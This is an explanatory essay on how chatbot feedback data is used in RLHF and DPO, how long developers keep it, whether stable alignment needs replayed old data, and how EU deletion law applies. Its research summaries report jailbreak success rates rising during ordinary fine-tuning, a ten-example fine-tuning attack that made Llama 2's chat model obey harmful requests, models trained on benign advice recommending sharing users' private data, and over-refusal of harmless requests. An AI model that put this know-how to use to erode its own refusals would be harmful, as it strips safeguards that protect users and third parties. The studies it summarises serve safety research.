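# Data deletion rights and the stability of AI alignment

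## What feedback data is and where copies of it end up

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on records of how people judged their replies. This feedback data includes ratings, corrections and the conversations they refer to. Developers use it to shape behavior, such as making a model admit what it does not know or refuse to help with a crime, and they may store it for years so that later training does not undo the result. Much of it is also personal data, and privacy law in the European Union and a number of other places gives people a limited right to demand that such data about them be deleted or to object to its use.

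A user who has compared 40 pairs of chatbot replies over a few months, clicking on the better one each time, might ask the developer to delete everything. The developer could delete the stored records, keep them but stop using them, or remove whatever its models learned from the 40 choices, which is much harder. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others, though people on both sides of the argument about deletion often talk as if it does.

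Suppose, for illustration, that the developer holds 1,000,000 comparisons from 50,000 people, and that 1,000 of those people withdraw each year. The average contributor has 20 comparisons. The user with 40 has twice the average but accounts for only 0.004% of the table. If the people who withdraw are typical, a year of withdrawals removes about 20,000 comparisons, or 2%, and five years remove 10% unless new contributors fill the gap.

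### From a choice to a behavior

Suppose that in one of the 40 conversations, the user pasted in a landlord's letter about a withheld deposit and asked for help replying. The chatbot wrote two drafts, one that sounded confident about the law and one that included a caveat that the rules differ from place to place. The user picked the second. The developer now has a row of data containing the prompt (including the landlord's letter), the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Records in this form are called preference data. A lone thumbs-up is also feedback data, but it is not yet a comparison because there is no second reply.

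Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way of turning such rows into behavior, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that the developer has already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score replies as people would. This is often a copy of the first model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number. The scoring rests on an assumption named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry: the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. For each comparison the reward model incurs a loss of

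$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two drafts to the landlord get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the draft that the user chose is ahead by one point, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it is behind by one point, the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the average loss over all the rows is low. The user in the example supplies 40 terms of a million in that average.

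A finished reward model can score replies that nobody has ever rated, and the next stage relies on this. The language model writes replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same model at the start of training. The second term measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse into repeating a few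 high-scoring answers.

This last stage relies on the reward model rather than directly on the user's clicks, but it may well reuse the user's prompts. In the standard formulation, the prompts for reinforcement learning come from the same dataset as the comparisons, so the landlord's letter can go through training a second time, with new replies.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that maximizes the quantity above has the form

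$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. In practice $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model and its starting point:

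$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}\right)$$

In DPO, each comparison acts on the language model itself, raising the probability of the chosen reply and lowering that of the rejected one. The effect is stronger when the model currently ranks the two replies in the wrong order. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, DPO still penalizes drift, through a built-in comparison with the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as the older method in tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also contrasts these two uses of preference data, and *Deep Reinforcement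 Learning* (2026) still teaches both, along with newer variants and methods in which an AI model supplies the judgments.

Whether a developer uses RLHF or DPO matters to a user who wants everything deleted. RLHF uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which the developer can keep after deleting every comparison and use to train the next chatbot. DPO has no separate reward model, but a developer that wants to repeat the training needs the comparisons themselves, so it has a stronger reason to keep them. DPO can also leave the data in a second model. When the original starting model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the chosen replies from the same comparisons and use it as the reference model.

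### Whose data it is

The user is the obvious person with a claim. There are at least two others.

Developers pay people to judge model replies. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists crowd workers alongside users as a source of training data, and OpenAI sends selected content to outside firms for annotation. Raters may do more than choose between replies. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers decide whether a reply was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, and Google uses the suggestions to improve later replies. One row of preference data may therefore hold a user's prompt and a paid rater's judgment. If the rater asks for deletion, it is far from clear that the user's prompt should be deleted too, while deleting the prompt at the user's request leaves the rater's judgment with nothing to refer to.

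Feedback data can also include information about people who never used the chatbot, such as the landlord. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about others when a user supplies it, and gives the example of an email from a named contact. Anthropic has a notice for people who are not registered users but whose data its services may process incidentally. These people have no account and no privacy setting to switch off, and most of them will never learn that the record exists. Someone who suspects it does can write to Anthropic, which asks for details such as a screenshot of the reply that contained the information and the prompt that led to it. This procedure is workable when a model repeats the landlord's address, but it doesn't help if the landlord's letter is in a training file and no model ever reproduces it.

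Companies also collect much more than the reply that a person rates. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). When people who have switched off Google's activity setting give feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats as context, including any files in them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the whole conversation behind a rating may be used for training even if the user has opted out of training in general. ChatGPT's feedback form carries a notice to this effect, but a person who opted out a year ago and clicks thumbs down today still allows that conversation to be used for training, probably without thinking of it as opting back in.

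### The copies

By this point the landlord's letter exists in several places, and they differ a good deal in how easily a developer can find it.

The conversation log stores the user's chat history. It is tied to an account, so a search for the account finds the conversation. The comparison table, which the developer uses for training, is usually stored separately. For example, when a programmer rates a reply on OpenAI's testing page, the company's feedback systems receive the conversation up to that moment, including uploaded files. Deleting a conversation from the log leaves the table unchanged unless someone has linked the two.

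Some developers will also have a replay store, which holds old training examples, or substitutes for them, to mix into later training so that the model does not lose its earlier behavior. Experiments are needed to determine how much replay contributes to stable behavior. For deletion purposes, the store is one more file of old rows, which the developer keeps because the model has already learned from them.

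Feedback data in the evaluation set is easy to overlook. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and use them to test whether a reward model or a new version of the chatbot agrees with people. A promise to stop training on someone's data doesn't remove their comparisons from this set, because the set isn't used for training. Developers also have a good reason to keep them, since changing the test makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's.

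The reward model and the released model contain no rows of data. The 40 comparisons made tiny adjustments to billions of weights, mixed with the adjustments from everyone else's comparisons. The comparisons can still do harm, because models sometimes memorize training examples and can reproduce them closely when prompted. The DPO loss gives some idea of which text is at risk. It depends on the probability of a reply given a prompt, so it doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the landlord's letter, which was in the prompt. But if a chosen reply repeated the landlord's name and address, training made that text more probable. If a developer publishes a model's weights for download, copies also end up on other people's machines, and a deletion request to the developer won't remove those.

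A user can request erasure, withdraw consent or object, and each has a different effect. Erasure is the deletion of personal data at the request of the person it concerns, a right set out for the EU in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Withdrawing consent ends a permission that an organization relied on for some use of the data. An objection is a demand to stop a use that the organization justified by its own or others' interests, without asking permission. The difference matters in practice because OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* and Google's notice both give such "legitimate interests" as the basis for most training on chats, and a user cannot withdraw consent that the company never relied on. Machine unlearning is a technique rather than a right. It changes a trained model so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

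### How long Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules for their consumer chatbots and have separate terms for business customers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists its main retention periods. OpenAI last updated its European policy in June 2026, and Google last updated the questions and answers attached to its notice in May 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
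|---|---|---|---|
| Rated conversations | 5 years | No fixed period | Up to 3 years after review |
| Human-reviewed conversations | No separate period | No separate period | Up to 3 years |
| Safety-flagged conversations | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Longer than usual for safety or legal reasons; no fixed period | Longer than usual for security and abuse prevention; no fixed period |
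| What a user's deletion removes | The chat, from storage within 30 days | The chat, within 30 days, unless de-identified for training or held for safety or legal reasons | Saved activity, but not chats that people have reviewed |
| Models already trained | The data stays in | No statement in its article on training | No statement in its notice |

No technical requirement determines these periods, and companies can shorten or lengthen them. Anthropic's rules once set a ten-year period for data associated with feedback, and now set five. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that lets the company train on ordinary chats, and extended retention to five years for users who allow it. The company's stated reasons were more capable models and more accurate detection of harmful content.

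It is unclear whether the user with 40 comparisons could get Anthropic to delete them by deleting the chats. Switching off the training setting keeps both old and new chats out of future training, and deleting a chat keeps that chat out. But the company lists the five-year period for feedback separately from the 30-day rule for deleted chats, and it doesn't say in its article whether deleting a rated chat also deletes the copy stored with the rating. Elsewhere, it warns that rights over the training dataset "are limited" and that acting on requests about it is complex.

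OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations. Its 30-day deletion rule has an exception for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and the European policy connects that exception to users who allow training. For these users, the rule may not cover the copy they are most likely to care about. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a file saved separately from it, so a landlord's letter that the user uploaded can remain after the conversation about it is deleted. OpenAI also keeps a record of the deletion request to show that it complied.

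Google acknowledges the same difficulty. It keeps chats that human reviewers have seen even after the user deletes the saved activity, and says this is because the chats are no longer connected to the user's account.

To protect users, all three companies separate a conversation from its account before using it in this way, so reviewers, engineers and anyone who steals the data see the text without a name attached. This also means that a search for the user's account no longer finds the user's rows. The text still isn't anonymous, because the landlord's letter contains a name and an address. A developer could make deletion work by keeping a locked list that connects rows to accounts, but every row would remain traceable to a person for as long as the list existed. Developers currently decide whether that risk is worse than being unable to find and delete a user's rows.

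The case for keeping data against the user's wishes looks strongest for safety-flagged conversations. Someone who has tried to get weapon instructions from a chatbot has an obvious motive to delete the evidence. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to train the models its safeguards team uses to detect abuse, even if the user has not allowed training. The seven-year retention period for safety scores is harder to defend on these grounds. The flagged chat may be deleted after two years, so its score can stay on file for another five years with no conversation to check it against.

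Only Anthropic directly addresses what happens to data in models already trained. It tells users who delete chats or switch off the setting that their data will remain in existing models and in training runs already under way. OpenAI comes closest when it discusses false statements about people in ChatGPT's output. It says it will consider requests for correction or removal based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". If Anthropic had trained a Claude model on the user's 40 comparisons, they would still affect the model after the last stored copy was deleted.

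## Does stable alignment depend on replaying old data?

Deleting the user's 40 comparisons does not change a model that has already learned from them, but the developer may want to keep them for later training. Developers update their models repeatedly, and an update that teaches something new can weaken behavior the model already had, which researchers call forgetting. The standard protection is replay, the reuse of old examples during these updates.

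Alignment is stable if the intended behavior survives further training. The argument that stable alignment depends on keeping people's records combines three claims: later training needs some signal from the past, that signal must come from the original records, and it must include a particular person's records. To refuse that person's deletion request on these grounds, a developer would need all three claims to be true, and the strength of the evidence varies widely among them.

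### Why new training undoes old behavior

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does. Each training step computes a gradient, which shows how the loss on a small batch of examples would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers that loss. The calculation ignores every example outside the batch. Write $g_{\text{new}}$ for the gradient on the new examples, $g_{\text{old}}$ for the gradient that the old examples would give, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. To a first approximation, one step on the new examples changes the loss on the old ones by

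$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so the old behavior improves along with the new, and negative when they point in opposing directions, so the old loss rises. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj et al., 2025) uses the sign of this product to tell examples that help each other from examples that interfere. Suppose the developer trains its chatbot on thousands of short, confident answers to trivia questions. The resulting weight changes might also make the chatbot drop the caveat from its reply to the landlord, although none of the new examples mentions tenancy law.

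A model's accuracy on old questions can fall very quickly when it is trained on new data. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then taught it to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 training steps.

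The facts were still in the model. When Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, it could answer nearly all of the other half, and this figure was still 96% at the end of the second round of training. The retraining could not have supplied those answers, since the two halves did not overlap. The model had instead lost the ability to turn stored facts into answers. During the first 150 steps of the second round, the gradients of the old and new tasks pointed in opposite directions, and the weights moved in nearly the same subspace as when the model had learned the old task, which suggests that training was reversing the earlier learning.

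Refusing a request and admitting ignorance are also ways for a model to use its knowledge, so aligned behavior may be fragile in the same way. The experiment is only an analogy, though, because it measured accuracy on factual questions and involved no human preferences.

### What replay adds

Replay puts the old examples back into the calculation. The developer trains on a mixture, which has the same effect as minimizing

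$$L = L(\text{new}) + \lambda \cdot L(\text{replay})$$

Here $L$ is the total loss that training is meant to reduce, $L(\text{new})$ is the average loss on the new examples, $L(\text{replay})$ is the average loss on the replayed examples, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the replay loss. For a stored prompt with a good answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. For a comparison, it is the reward model loss or the DPO loss.

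Developers usually set $\lambda$ indirectly, by choosing what share $r$ of the training examples should be old. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) includes the conversion $\lambda = r/(1-r)$ in its method. If 10% of the examples are old, $\lambda$ is about 0.11, and if half are old, it is 1.

A training step on the mixture changes the old loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\big(g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{replay}}\big)$$

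If the replayed examples resemble the old ones, the second product is positive and works against the damage. It starts close to zero, because a model that has mastered the old examples has almost no gradient on them, and grows as the model starts to forget. Replay therefore tends to repair damage soon after it happens instead of preventing it. Zheng and colleagues saw this in their biography experiment. Even with 20% of the old questions stored for replay, the model first lost its learned way of answering them and then recovered it. By the end of training it answered 77% correctly, compared with 11% without replay.

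More replay is not always better. Fang and colleagues cite earlier researchers' upper bound on the loss of safety. One term is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so in theory a heavier replay weight $\lambda$ should help. But in their tests on Llama 3, with replay text that the model had generated, harmful replies to one set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when the replay share went from 10% to 30%. They suspect that the extra text added noise.

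### From Llama 2 to continued pretraining

Meta ran into forgetting while building Llama 2. Its 2023 report describes several rounds of training in which the model wrote many replies to each prompt and Meta kept the ones that the reward model scored highest. One round used only samples from the round before, and the resulting model got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier rounds and reported, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. The replayed samples were the model's own writing rather than people's comparisons of replies.

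*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three preference tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarizing Reddit posts, and writing positive film reviews. It stored and replayed 1% of the comparisons from each earlier task. For each stored prompt, the method calculates how probable each reply should have been after training on the old task, then penalizes the model for moving away from those probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score on earlier tasks rose by 0.006 with the better version of the method and fell by 0.026 with DPO. But every method tested replayed 1% of the old data, so the experiment doesn't show how much any of them would have forgotten without replay.

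The evidence on how much replay is enough is much cleaner for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of mostly English text, and then on 200 billion tokens of German. Without replay, its loss on the old text rose from 2.17 to 3.56, which is like going from choosing among about 9 equally likely next tokens to choosing among about 35. Replacing 1% of the German with old text held the loss to 2.83, which prevented about half of the forgetting, and replacing 25% held it to 2.33. Replay raised the loss on German only slightly, from 1.11 without replay to 1.12 with 1% and 1.16 with 25%.

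When the new text was a more recent collection in English, the model forgot much less even without replay, and 1% replay prevented two thirds of that forgetting. The amount of old data a developer needs therefore depends on how different the new data is from the old.

Abbes and colleagues extended this work to models of up to 6 billion parameters, which learned English, French and German in sequence. Devoting a quarter of each batch to old text was a better use of computing power than making the model bigger, but increasing that share to half was not. They kept all of the old text because disk space is cheap compared with the memory on the chips used for training. Disk space is also cheap for a developer that stores feedback data, so the developer has no engineering reason to delete any of it.

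*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the share of old data in each batch as the model trains. The method scores each old example by its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how far the model has forgotten it, and gives each new example a comparable score for how much the model still has to learn from it. The highest-scoring examples of both kinds fill the batch. The share of old data started at zero, because the model had not yet forgotten anything, and rose to between 19% and 32% by the end of training. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, this method cut forgetting by 43% compared with a fixed share of 10%, and the model made equal progress on the new material.

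All three pretraining studies measure how well a model predicts general text and performs on tests of knowledge and reasoning. They support the premise about alignment only by analogy, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could fade faster or slower than its ability to predict English.

### Does later training need a signal from the past?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with preference data in *LifeAlign*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six datasets in sequence, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and truthfulness. They measured forgetting as the model's final score on each earlier task minus its score right after learning that task, averaged across those tasks. The average was −13.36 points with no protection against forgetting and −4.46 with ordinary replay of stored examples.

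LifeAlign reached +0.91, meaning the model ended up slightly better at the old tasks. It stores a random 20% of each task's comparisons and adds two other protections. One gives less weight to comparisons the model already gets right, so a comparison where the model gives the chosen reply a 90% probability counts for a hundredth of its usual loss. The other weakens the parts of each weight update that overlap with earlier updates. Li and colleagues cite privacy as the reason to develop a version without stored examples, but they leave that to future work, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on storing them.

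How well these scores measure alignment is also debatable. Each score averages three numbers, two of which measure how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer. The third is a grade from another language model, and replay reduced the loss in that grade only from −9.21 to −6.66. However, the model with replay did finish with better grades across the six tasks, 49 compared with 40 for the model without it.

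Research on safety behavior mostly uses supervised examples, which pair a prompt with one good reply, rather than comparisons between replies. Fang and colleagues trained four open models on math, common-sense or medical questions and checked their replies to harmful requests during training. Llama 3's share of harmful replies on one jailbreak test rose from 10.5% to 22.9% while it was learning to solve math problems that had nothing to do with safety. Ordinary training can evidently weaken refusals unintentionally, although the size of the effect varies. *DataRx* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that well-meaning users are unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. It reports that Mistral, initially the least safe model in its tests, became substantially less safe even at a cautious learning rate.

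Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data usually makes a model's replies less harmful. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus varying numbers of safety examples. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful), replies to harmful prompts averaged 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 randomly chosen ones and 0.57 with 1,000. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests as well. The experiment may be weaker evidence about forgetting than the title suggests, because the paper describes the model only as Llama 2 7B. If this was the base version rather than the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, the added examples were teaching the model to refuse for the first time.

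Good evidence supports the claim that later training needs a signal from the past, but that signal need not be a stored example. In the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues froze the network's lower layers so that training could not change them. Without replaying any old questions, the model still answered 44% of them correctly, compared with 11% with no protection and 77% with replay. They also tested freezing on safety behavior. Training Llama 2's chat model on ten examples written to make it obey every instruction raised the success rate of harmful requests to 99.8%, but freezing the six lowest layers held it to 1.15%. This was a deliberate attack rather than an ordinary update, but it shows that keeping old weights can protect old behavior.

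RLHF and DPO penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, so a developer that has deleted every preference comparison can still use the old model as a reference. This would satisfy a user who only wants their stored data deleted, but not one who also wants its influence removed, because the old model still carries that influence.

### Does the signal have to come from the original records?

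Outsiders can rarely test whether stable alignment depends on replaying old data, because few models' original safety data is public. Of the four models Fang and colleagues studied, only OLMo 2 meets this condition. The table gives the average share of harmful replies after further training on mixtures with 10% safety examples, drawn from different sources. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets made for other purposes.

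| Safety examples mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Original | 0.60% | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |

For OLMo 2, replaying the original examples worked better than replaying nothing and much better than replaying either public dataset. But examples the model generated itself did at least as well as the originals, at 0.50%. On this evidence, the original records are useful, but a good substitute can replace them.

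Two features of the test limit the conclusions it supports. OLMo 2 gave so few harmful replies even without protection that there was little forgetting to prevent, and the gap between 0.60% and 0.50% is too small to rank the two sources. Fang and colleagues also used a version of OLMo 2 from before its preference training, and the original records were example answers to imitate, so it is still unclear whether human preference comparisons are as easy to replace.

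The best argument in the table for keeping original records is that a poor substitute can do serious harm. BeaverTails made three of the four models far more harmful than using no safety data, probably because it contains many noisy examples. Aegis helped three models and hurt OLMo 2. Randomly mixing public safety data also gave "highly inconsistent results" in *DataRx*. A developer that deletes records known to work on its model and replaces them with whatever is freely available runs a real risk of making the model more harmful.

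Even good safety data can miss the problem. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on advice that is sensible in one setting and tested them in another where the same advice is wrong. After training on examples that encouraged people to keep and share research data, the models were more likely to recommend that a mobile app keep or share its users' private data. After they were trained on examples about choosing farm animals by sex, their share of unacceptable replies to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.

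For the privacy case, Bakman and colleagues found that mixing in up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the number of training examples, did not reliably reduce the effect, but adding new examples from the affected area did. General alignment tests barely detected the problem. A developer can write new examples only for problems it knows about, whereas a large archive of old comparisons might cover an area that nobody thought to test. This is a fair reason to retain data broadly, but its strength depends on what the archive contains, and users' past questions may not cover the area that breaks next either.

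Whether substitutes can replace old data also depends on how much the exact content matters. Self-generated replay worked poorly in the biography experiment, where fewer than 20% of the generated examples were usable and accuracy on the old questions reached only 19%. An invented person has one correct birthday, so a model that gets it wrong produces a wrong training example. A good refusal can take many forms. In the safety test on Llama 2's chat model, ten new refusals, none of them from the original data, were enough to bring its refusal rate back from 0% to about 99%. Comparisons probably fall in between. Many reflect common preferences, such as preferring clear answers, but some record a judgment that a substitute may not reproduce, as when a rater with legal training notices that a confident answer is wrong.

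Results from pretraining suggest the same thing by analogy. Alibaba has not released the original training data for its Qwen3.5 models, so Thede and colleagues used text from the training data of Nvidia's Nemotron models instead. When the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learned German, this substitute cut the increase in loss on general text from 0.419 to 0.028, a 93% reduction. It cut forgetting on tests of knowledge and reasoning by only 43%. Thede and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between the substitute text and the abilities tested.

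### Does it have to include a particular person's records?

None of these experiments removes one person's records and measures how the model's behavior changes, but their designs make it unlikely that a typical person's rows are necessary for stability. If the developer with 1,000,000 comparisons replayed a random 1% of them, as in COPR, it would use 10,000 rows, and there is a 67% chance that none of the user's 40 would be among them. Since the developer would accept that outcome, it could hardly claim that its model's stability requires those 40 rows.

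The choice of safety examples can matter, but mainly because it determines which kinds are included. When Pham and colleagues repeated their random draws, the margin of error in the harm score was 0.11 points with 150 safety examples and 0.03 with 1,000. Choosing 150 refusals spread evenly across types of harm lowered the score from 1.48 to 1.19. With 1,000 examples, the advantage almost disappeared (0.53 against 0.57). In the most efficient case, 100 selected examples cut the score by 41%. Those examples amounted to 0.5% of the ordinary training data, not the 0.05% stated in the abstract. A developer that loses one refusal of a request for weapon instructions can therefore usually replace it with another.

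*Replay on Demand* selects old examples according to what the model is forgetting at that moment, so nobody knows in advance which ones it will use. Thede and colleagues found that its selections followed broad categories. The method sampled some types of web text at up to 2.1 times their share of the pool, and mathematics textbooks at less than their share. It needed a large and varied pool with enough text of each type, but any particular document could be missing.

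The argument for keeping a particular person's records is stronger when few other people have supplied similar ones. Suppose that only 50 of the million comparisons concern tenancy law and that the user supplied 40 of those. Deleting the user's 40 would remove most of the developer's data on the subject, and the results on context confusion suggest that a large stock of general safety data might not make up for the loss. The developer could still replace them, with some expense and delay, by asking other people to compare replies to questions about tenancy law.

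Many withdrawals pose more risk than one, but at 2% a year the developer would still have 900,000 comparisons after five years, 90 times as many as it needs for 1% replay. The greater danger is uneven withdrawal. If most of the people who rated replies in one language withdrew their data after a breach, the total would hardly change, but the developer might no longer have enough examples to protect the model's behavior in that language.

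### What developers disclose about replay

Little is public about whether leading developers replay old preference data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reserve the right to keep some feedback for years, but this doesn't show whether they use it in later training runs. Meta's account of Llama 2 is more specific than most, but it describes reusing replies that the model wrote. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 30% replay when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens, but this was pretraining text. According to Fang and colleagues, developers rarely disclose their original alignment data even when they publish a model's weights.

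Outsiders cannot check a developer's claim that it needs old comparisons to keep its models safe. The developer could test the claim with fairly little compute by running the same update on a small model with the old comparisons, with substitutes, and with neither. It could then measure how often each version refuses harmful requests and expresses uncertainty about questions it can't answer.

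## How EU deletion rules apply to stored feedback

A developer that has run such a test still needs a legal ground to refuse to delete anyone's comparisons. In the EU, the GDPR sets those grounds, and evidence about forgetting matters only when a ground depends on how much the developer needs the data.

Suppose the user with 40 comparisons lives in Lyon and writes to the developer on March 1, asking it to delete everything it holds about them, including their ratings. The developer trained on the 40 comparisons last October, replayed them in January and plans to replay them again in May.

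### Is a preference personal data?

The GDPR covers any information about a living person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. The landlord's letter plainly qualifies. The click can qualify too, although "the second reply is better" looks like a statement about the replies. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script are personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, it held that people's opinions are by nature closely linked to them. On that reasoning, a choice between two replies is personal data about the person who chose, whether that was a user or a paid rater.

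Under *EDPS v SRB*, whether data is personal also depends on who holds it. Coded records may be anonymous data for a recipient that has no realistic way to break the code, but they are personal data for the organization that holds the key. A developer that keeps a list connecting rows to accounts therefore can't treat its comparison table as anonymous.

### Consent, legitimate interest and contract

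Every use of personal data, including storage, needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. The realistic grounds for feedback are the person's consent, the developer's legitimate interest, and a contract with the person.

A user can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason. Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so a developer that obtained consent with one click can't require a signed letter to withdraw it.

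A user whose data the developer holds under legitimate interest can object under Article 21, but only for reasons related to their own situation. A dispute with a landlord that may end up in court would be a plausible reason. The developer must then stop processing the data unless it can demonstrate that it has "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the user's interests or that it needs the data for legal claims.

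A paid rater whose data the developer holds under a contract has fewer grounds for demanding deletion, because neither Article 7(3) nor Article 21 applies to data needed to perform a contract. The rater's position improves when the job ends. The developer needed a record of the judgments to check and pay for the work, but replaying them three years later is hardly part of performing that contract. The developer would probably have to rely on legitimate interest for the replay, which would give the rater a right to object. Often, though, an outside firm employs the rater, and the developer sees only an ID number. If the developer has no realistic way to connect that number to a person, the judgment may not count as personal data when the developer holds it.

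Stopping an organization from using data and getting the data erased are separate steps. In *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, lists six grounds for erasure, of which a person needs at least one: the data is no longer necessary for its purpose; the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal ground for using the data; they have successfully objected to its use; the organization used it unlawfully; another law requires deletion; or an online service collected it from a child on the basis of consent.

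| | User who consented | User under legitimate interest | Paid rater under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to stop future use | Withdraw, with no reason needed | Object, for reasons in their own situation | No direct way while the contract ground applies |
| Likeliest ground for erasure | Consent withdrawn | Successful objection | Data no longer necessary |
| What the developer must show to keep the data | Another valid legal ground | Compelling grounds that override the user's interests | That the contract still requires the data |

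The landlord never consented and has no contract with the developer, so legitimate interest is the only realistic ground for keeping the letter. That means the landlord can object too, but is unlikely to find out that the developer has it.

### Why each replay needs its own ground

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of what an organization did before the withdrawal, which helps developers a good deal. If the user from Lyon had consented, the training in October and the replay in January would both remain lawful after March 1. The developer could defend the resulting model by pointing out that it had permission at the time. An objection also applies only to later processing. If the developer's interest outweighed the user's in October, an objection in March doesn't change that.

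The same rule does not justify the replays in May. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, which includes each replay, so the developer needs a legal ground that is valid in May. It also needs one in April, when the 40 rows are only held in the replay store, because storage is processing too.

The developer needs a legal ground for replay even if it has the same purpose as the original training, namely a chatbot that behaves well. Having the same purpose spares the developer from having to justify a change of purpose, but it doesn't replace a legal ground that has ended.

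A more serious answer is to change the legal ground. Withdrawal leads to erasure only if no other ground remains, so the developer could say that from March 1 it holds the rows under legitimate interest. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent reject this. An organization that asked for consent must be prepared to stop processing the data when the person withdraws it, because offering a choice and then ignoring the answer is unfair. A developer that believes it will need feedback even if users later change their minds should therefore say so and rely on legitimate interest from the start. That is honest, but the developer will have to defend its need for the data whenever someone objects.

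The developer could still use the old model or its reward model in May, because doing so would not require opening the 40 records. Whether the weights count as personal data is a separate question.

### Does safety justify keeping the rows?

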